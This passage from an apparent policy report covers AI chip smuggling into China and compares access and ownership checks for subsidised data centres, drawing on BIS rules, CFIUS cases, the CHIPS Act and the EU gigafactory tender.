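An unsigned paper circulating in Washington drew attention to the gap shortly before the guidance appeared. One person in the chip industry estimated that suppliers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips this way, according to Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. No published count supports that figure.

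FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that the sales were illegal all along and objects that the buyers may keep using the chips. BIS had been applying a headquarters test since 2023, which supports the claim that the sales were illegal, but sellers could reply that the government had created the confusion. The buyers were subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so their ultimate parents would have been easy to identify.

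### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimate of smuggling, in "H100 equivalents", the computing power of one H100. It estimates the total in two ways:

1. **From diversion cases.** It adds up alleged cases, which come to about 282,000 equivalents. It then allows for false allegations, chips that never reached China and cases that nobody has detected. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling has come to light, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. The result is about 530,000.
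2. **From the resale market.** It multiplies the estimated number of Chinese dealers by the chips each sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The result is about 700,000.

Combining the two gives about 660,000 through 2025, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
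| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

For comparison, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at a little over 460,000 equivalents. The similarity of the three estimates is weaker support than it appears, because Zakaria and Epoch AI both built on the work of CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that extrapolated from known cases.

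Trade records are a more independent source. China recorded $3.8bn of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6bn of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, the $3.2bn gap would buy about 180,000 equivalents. Some of the gap could reflect differences in how the two countries record goods passing through Malaysia.

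The argument that known cases overstate the problem is that some of the chips ordered may not have been delivered. Of the $2.5bn in the Super Micro case, prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510m of servers, or about 29,000 equivalents, went to China within a few weeks. According to the plea deal in Operation Gatekeeper, 1,776 chips probably reached China. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $44m, just over a quarter of the advertised $160m. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases also make up 89% of Epoch AI's list, and Megaspeed may have diverted nothing.

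Known cases may understate the scale of smuggling because some smugglers are never caught. Investigations also take years to become public, so the list for 2025 is probably incomplete. Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total exceeds the sum of the allegations. But it based its detection rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and investigators may notice a $2.5bn scheme more easily than a false tax return.

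Both arguments can be right, because prosecutors can exaggerate a particular case while missing many others. Smuggling of several hundred thousand equivalents seems likely, though the evidence does not support a more precise figure. Chinese companies' total access was larger, since these estimates exclude chips they rented or owned outside China.

### Too few inspectors

BIS has few people to find diverted chips. In the early 2020s it had about a dozen officers posted abroad and completed somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year, on goods ranging from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. Those numbers may be higher now. Visiting each of Malaysia's 55 working data centres twice a year would take 110 checks, about a tenth of the annual total in the early 2020s. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth more than five times BIS's budget request for 2027.

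The November 2026 rule adds licence applications from five countries and questions about remote customers worldwide. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS has not shown how much diversion the new licences would prevent compared with better enforcement of the old ones.

Prosecutions have increased. The government counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. BIS announced nearly $420m in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026, but up to $347m of that came from Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software (Fortune, 2026). Prison terms can be short. In June 2026, a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough,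 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### Breaches by foreign-owned companies

The clearest public breach of a mitigation agreement involves T-Mobile, the American phone company controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile accepted security conditions in 2018 so it could merge with its rival Sprint. In August 2024 CFIUS announced that the company had paid a $60m penalty for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and failing to report some incidents promptly.

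T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger. It said the problems affected information from a small number of law-enforcement requests, the data never left the law-enforcement community, and it had reported the issue promptly. CFIUS therefore seems to have depended largely on the company for the facts. The penalty came about three years after the breaches. Neither CFIUS nor T-Mobile suggested that Deutsche Telekom had obtained the data.

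The delay was longer for Suirui's unreviewed purchase of Jupiter Systems. The president ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter in July 2025, about five years after the purchase. In February 2026 the Justice Department had to sue to enforce the order (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Sues to Enforce President Trump’s Order*, 2026). It was the first such lawsuit (Paul Weiss, *DOJ Files First-Ever Complaint to Enforce Presidential Divestment Order in CFIUS Matter*, 2026).

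### Law, information and staffing

| Case | Main failure | Who got round the check, or met none | Role of foreign investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Information | A front company, allegedly with help from the seller's side | None known |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Information | Resellers | None in the supplier, though a Chinese company owned one defendant's employer |
| Rentals from Megaspeed | Law | A customer | The customer paid in advance |
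| Sales to Chinese companies' foreign units | Law and its enforcement | Buyers with Chinese parents | The parents owned the buyers |
| T-Mobile | Information | Not disclosed | A foreign owner controlled the company |
| Jupiter Systems | Information and staffing | A buyer that nobody had reviewed | The buyer was the foreign investor |

More inspectors would help most where officials know what they are looking for. BIS could have visited the Southeast Asian buyer's warehouse before $2.5bn of servers passed through it. More inspectors could not have stopped the rentals from Megaspeed while officials considered them legal, and repeated visits did not establish where Megaspeed's chips were.

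Investment screening would have caught few of the chip cases, because the front companies and resellers bought goods and Alibaba's affiliate bought computing time.

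## How can a support scheme carry a separate access check?

A government that helps pay for a data centre can write access rules into its contract with the owner. The owner wants the money and has usually agreed to audits already, so it has good reason to accept. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the front companies and resellers in the smuggling cases had no reason to apply for a subsidy.

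A government can combine public support with an access check in three main ways. It can write access conditions into the subsidy, as the EU does for its gigafactories. It can trade access for investment, as the United States did with the Gulf states. Or it can check every large site under a general law, whoever funds it, and pay subsidies only to sites that pass.

| | Conditions in the subsidy | Access traded for investment | Check on every large site |
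|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Funded sites or companies | Parties to the deal | All sites above a set size |
| Cost to the state | Recipients may want more money for stricter terms | Little cash, but security becomes negotiable | Staff to examine sites that get no public money |
| Speed | As slow as the funding process | As fast as the negotiators | Slow to legislate, then quicker for each site |
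| Leverage | Unpaid instalments and repayment of past ones | Chips or permits not yet granted | Fines and the power to refuse a customer |
| When the subsidy ends | Conditions usually lapse with the contract | No direct effect, though leverage falls once each side has what it wanted | The check continues |

### Who may own and run an EU gigafactory

The EU attaches its conditions to the computing time that public bodies agree to buy. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the legal framework, and the EuroHPC JU tender fills in the details.

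Every bidder must name a coordinator to lead the project. The coordinator must have its headquarters in the EU, and people or companies established in the EU must control it. The tender also requires the individuals behind the coordinator to be EU nationals.

Control means the possibility of "decisive influence", whether or not anyone uses it. A veto over the budget or over the appointment of senior managers can be enough. Officials also trace ownership through each layer. In one of the tender's examples, two EU companies and an EU citizen directly hold 80% of a bidder, but foreign owners behind the two companies control 60% of the bidder's shares.

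Under the EU test, a foreign lender, guarantor, supplier or customer can also count as controlling a company that depends on it heavily enough. American investment screening is narrower on this point because it does not cover most loans. However, only the coordinator has to pass the EU test.

The hosting entity, which runs the machines, need only be established in a member state, so a foreign group's European subsidiary could qualify. The tender forbids bidders from subcontracting core technical work to companies established outside the EU, but it counts staff temporarily transferred from a foreign company in the contractor's group as the contractor's own personnel. If a foreign group owned the operator, the group's engineers could apparently run the machines without breaking the subcontracting ban.

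For other consortium members, eligibility depends on the country where they are established. The regulation allows the EU to exclude outsiders whose participation would harm its "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". The tender admits companies from OECD countries, from countries that have certain agreements with the EU, and from members of Pax Silica, the American-led chip supply group. The list of eligible countries includes the United Arab Emirates and Qatar but not Saudi Arabia or China.

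EuroHPC JU prefers bidders to set up a new project company, which may weaken the country test. The test applies to "involved entities", a term that covers bidders, consortium members and subcontractors but does not mention a project company's shareholders. A Saudi fund could not join a consortium, but under this wording it might be able to buy a stake in the project company.

The regulation holds suppliers to the same eligibility conditions as consortium members and has no separate category of high-risk supplier. Suppliers that join a consortium face stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Bidders can earn up to 8 of the 100 technical points for supply-chain security, which includes avoiding dependence on one vendor and complying with export controls. Infobae reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain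 hardware.

Bidders declare their own ownership, and the EU's validation service asks for documents only from bidders that pass the evaluation. Its finding is normally valid for 36 months. The coordinator must report any change of control at once, and EuroHPC JU may end the contract if an ineligible country gains control.

### Who may use a gigafactory

The regulation has separate rules for users. Computing time that the EU buys is for users who live, are established or are located in a member state or an associated country. Because the test is based on location rather than ownership, a Chinese company's European subsidiary could pass it unless EuroHPC JU's governing board adds further conditions.

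For the rest of the site, foreign users must meet the same conditions as foreign consortium members. A public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site, must approve in advance any access agreement with "entities from third countries" that might raise security concerns. The operator has to recognise such a case before it can refer it. The regulation leaves unclear whether a Chinese company's Irish subsidiary counts as an entity from China, because its definition of cooperation agreements expressly includes foreign-controlled companies, while the phrase "entities from third countries" does not.

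The tender makes an exception for anchor customers such as large cloud companies, but the regulation does not. These customers may "maintain operational autonomy" over the capacity they rent and the services they sell on it. Those services may fall outside the sovereignty conditions, which require data to be kept in the EU, governed by EU law and handled by staff based there. An American cloud company could therefore rent part of a gigafactory, run its services with its own staff and answer to American courts for its customers' data.

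The exception does not cover the screening of end users, which the tender requires across the whole site "without exception", including for capacity that cloud companies resell. So the EU gives up control over how anchor customers handle data but keeps a formal right to know who their customers are. That right will be hard to use because the operator does not normally see a cloud company's customer list. The cloud company would have to share names or let someone audit its checks. The governance body monitors the types of user and may "suggest" stronger measures.

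Screening counts for little when EuroHPC JU compares bids. It is one of several items in a category worth 15 of the 100 technical points. Technical points make up 40% of the quality score, which is half of the final score:

15 × 40% × 50% = 3 points out of 100

The number of chips is worth up to 12.5 points. A bid that scores below 9 of the 15 points fails, so no bidder can ignore security, but good user support could make up for weak screening.

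The contract lasts at most six and a half years, though a later upgrade would extend the public purchase. Without an upgrade, the contract could end long before the building wears out, and the regulation does not explain what would happen to the governance body once public funding ended.

The public buyers' financial leverage also depends on the size of the customer. For a large-scale project, the committed public money is €400m over five years, or €80m a year. At €2.50 per chip-hour, an illustrative price from the tender, a customer with 1,000 chips pays about €22m a year. If a breach allowed the public buyers to stop paying, the operator would lose more than it earned from that customer. But a customer with 4,000 chips would bring in about €88m a year, and the operator might prefer to keep it. The prospect of more public money in the second phase would strengthen the buyers' position.

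Nobody has tested these rules yet, because EuroHPC JU has not awarded a contract. Commissioner Virkkunen hopes projects can start within a year, according to ECO.

### Conditions that follow the company

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39bn for chip factories, places its main security conditions on the company. A recipient agrees not to materially expand chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years from the award. Under the Commerce Department's 2023 rule, an expansion is material if new floor space or production lines add more than 5% to a factory's capacity.

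The limits are looser for older types of chip. A recipient can expand an existing factory in one of those countries by up to 10%, or build a new one if at least 85% of its output goes into products used in that country. If the department objects to a planned expansion, the recipient has 45 days to prove that it has dropped the plan. Otherwise the government recovers the whole award.

The department can also recover the full award if a recipient knowingly takes part in joint research or a technology licensing effort with a "foreign entity of concern" on technology that raises national security concerns. The term includes companies on the Entity List and companies that the four governments control.

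Being able to recover its money gives the government leverage even after it has paid. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, was promised up to $6.6bn for its factories in Arizona, and a breach in the ninth year would put all the money it had received at risk. The EU pays in instalments, so most of the financial pressure ends with the last payment.

Conditions can still change if the government renegotiates the subsidy. In August 2025 the Commerce Department exchanged Intel's unpaid awards for shares in the company and dropped its construction milestones. The limits on expansion abroad remained. Congress had written them into the act, so officials had less freedom to bargain them away.

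The act's conditions do not cover who may enter a subsidised factory or buy its chips, because other laws govern those matters. A data-centre scheme could adopt the act's ten-year term and right of recovery, and forbid a subsidised cloud company from renting large amounts of computing power to restricted customers at any of its sites. Customers it turned away could still rent from an unsubsidised competitor.

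### Trading access, or checking every site

A trade is quicker to arrange than a subsidy scheme and can reach places where the government has no contract and little legal power. The US government obtained promises about customer checks in Abu Dhabi and Qatar because it controlled the supply of chips. But security then becomes one item in a negotiation that also covers investment, tariffs and defence. A host government that grants a foreign investor extra rights instead of a subsidy saves money once, but the investor may keep those rights for as long as it owns the shares.

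A general check removes access from that negotiation. No government has one that covers every large site, but BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access has some of the necessary features. It applies whoever funded the site, and according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS can also require a licence by notifying a company that particular items pose an unacceptable risk, without having to show what the company knew. The rule took effect three days after its release because BIS took comments only afterwards, while the EU's conditions may not apply to a working site until 2028, more than two years after the regulation.

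Because the rule leaves out American sites, it is no model for a government that wants to check sites on its own territory. A domestic check tied to a support scheme could work like this:

1. A law requires every site above a set amount of computing power to register.
2. The operator reports who administers the machines, who maintains the building, and the ultimate parent of each large customer.
3. A security agency decides whether those arrangements are acceptable, and looks again when the operator, a controlling owner or a large customer changes.
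4. The funding body pays each instalment only while the site's clearance is valid.

The funding body should not make the security decision itself, because its officials want the project to succeed. If a separate body decides, the subsidy adds a financial penalty to a check that would exist anyway, and the site remains subject to that check after the subsidy ends.

### One European site under every check

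Suppose a new project company wins a contract for a large-scale gigafactory. A European telecoms company owns 45% of it and acts as coordinator. A European pension fund owns 25%, and a state-owned investor from the Gulf owns 30% and has a board seat. The EU and the host country commit €400m to buy computing time. The site opens with 40,000 H100-class chips, and the Irish subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shenzhen rents 1,000 of them.

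| Authority | Party examined | Question | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC JU, with the EU's validation service | The coordinator | Who controls it? | The Gulf fund's rights in the project company |
| European Commission, under foreign subsidy rules | The bidder and its main suppliers | Does foreign state money distort competition? | Access of any kind |
| National investment screening authority | The Gulf fund | Does the stake threaten security? | A tenant without shares |
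| Public governance body | Foreign customers that the operator refers to it | Would their access harm EU interests? | Customers that the operator treats as European |
| BIS, through the chip supplier and the operator | The tenant and its ultimate parent | Does a restricted company get too much computing power? | The Gulf fund's staff, and smaller rentals |

The first checks on the Gulf fund come during the bid. If the project company needs 75% of votes to pass a budget, the fund can block one, because the other owners hold only 70%. The project company would then count as foreign-controlled and could not be the coordinator. It avoids this problem by naming the telecoms company as coordinator, which the tender allows. Evaluators might still object, since the coordinator must have real decision-making power. If budgets needed only two-thirds of votes, the fund could not block one alone.

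The bidder must also report foreign financial contributions of €4m or more from any one country over the previous three years, which would include a large payment from the fund. The Commission can prohibit the award if it finds that the money distorts competition. But a fund that paid a fair market price would raise no concern under those rules, even if it received the right to place engineers at the site.

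National screening is the best opportunity to examine the fund's rights, if national law covers a stake in a newly created company. The authority could approve the 30% stake on condition that the fund receives no technical reports and sends no staff. Its decision would not cover the tenant, which may arrive two years later. If the fund later sought control of the project company, the public governance body would have to approve the change.

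The operator screens the tenant first. If it checks only where the tenant is registered, it finds an Irish company and has no obvious reason to refer the contract to the governance body. If it traces ownership to the ultimate parent in Shenzhen, it should refer the contract.

The American rule is clearer. The tenant's ultimate parent is in China, and its 1,000 chips exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The chip supplier needs a licence if it knows of the rental before it ships. If the chips are already there, the operator needs one before it lets the tenant use them.

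The Gulf fund does not affect this result. The licence requirement would remain if the fund sold all its shares or the governments cancelled their purchases. It would disappear if the tenant left or cut its order to 757 chips, even if the fund kept its 30% stake, as long as no other restricted customer used the site. Renting through an American anchor customer would not remove the requirement, because, as Katten explains, the rule still applies when a tenant gets access through an intermediary.

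The European and American decisions are independent, so the governance body could approve the tenant and BIS refuse it, or the reverse. The two sets of rules can also conflict. The tender is meant to protect the site from foreign laws that apply inside the EU, while BIS expects the chip supplier to collect and keep records of the operator's customer checks. An operator that withheld those records to protect its customers' privacy could have trouble buying more chips.

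If the Gulf fund lends the operator an engineer after the screening decision, none of the five authorities will necessarily examine that person. The engineer could have administrator rights and be able to copy the weights of a European customer's model. The registration scheme described above would list the engineer, and the agency would judge the access on its merits. It could reach the same decision about a European contractor with the same rights.

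### Objections to a separate check

Bidders for a gigafactory already fill out several sets of forms and would reasonably object to another, but much of the information overlaps. The EU's validation service will already have mapped the coordinator's owners, and a security agency could reuse its findings if the law allowed the two to share confidential files. Operators outside the United States also need customer records for the American rule. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) advises companies to review their customers' ownership and how much computing power each one has. Most of the new work would involve administrators and building contractors, whom the other checks cover poorly. A size threshold would exempt small operators but miss some small rentals.

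A second worry is that investors will take their money to a country with fewer checks. A separate check could help an investor that wants only a financial return, because officials could clear its money without assuming that the money gives it access. An investor that wanted technical reports or places for its engineers might well leave, and the host country would have to decide whether it could accept losing the investment.

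Lenders may be harder to reassure, because they lend against long leases, and a lease is worth less as security if officials can refuse the tenant. In the European example, the Chinese tenant uses 2.5% of the chips, so losing it would matter little, but many sites depend on one or two customers. The agency could reduce the uncertainty by reviewing large tenants before the loan closes, within a fixed deadline. A change of tenant would still need a new review, so some of the extra financing cost would remain.

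The strongest objection is that a separate access check weakens the government's bargaining power. If the law fixes the access rules, a government cannot offer easier access to attract an investor, and it may lose the chance to demand unusual safeguards in exchange for money. The limit on offering easier access is deliberate, since it stops officials from weakening security to fill a gap in the budget. The government could still demand unusual safeguards if it treated the general check as a minimum and attached extra conditions to subsidies, such as surprise inspections or a ten-year right to recover the money. It could also still negotiate over price, jobs and reserved computing time.

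Governments can obtain some commitments only by bargaining. A domestic law could not have opened sites in Abu Dhabi to American monitoring, and a check on individual sites would not stop a subsidised company from building a factory in China. Governments will probably keep using deals abroad and conditions on companies alongside any general check at home.
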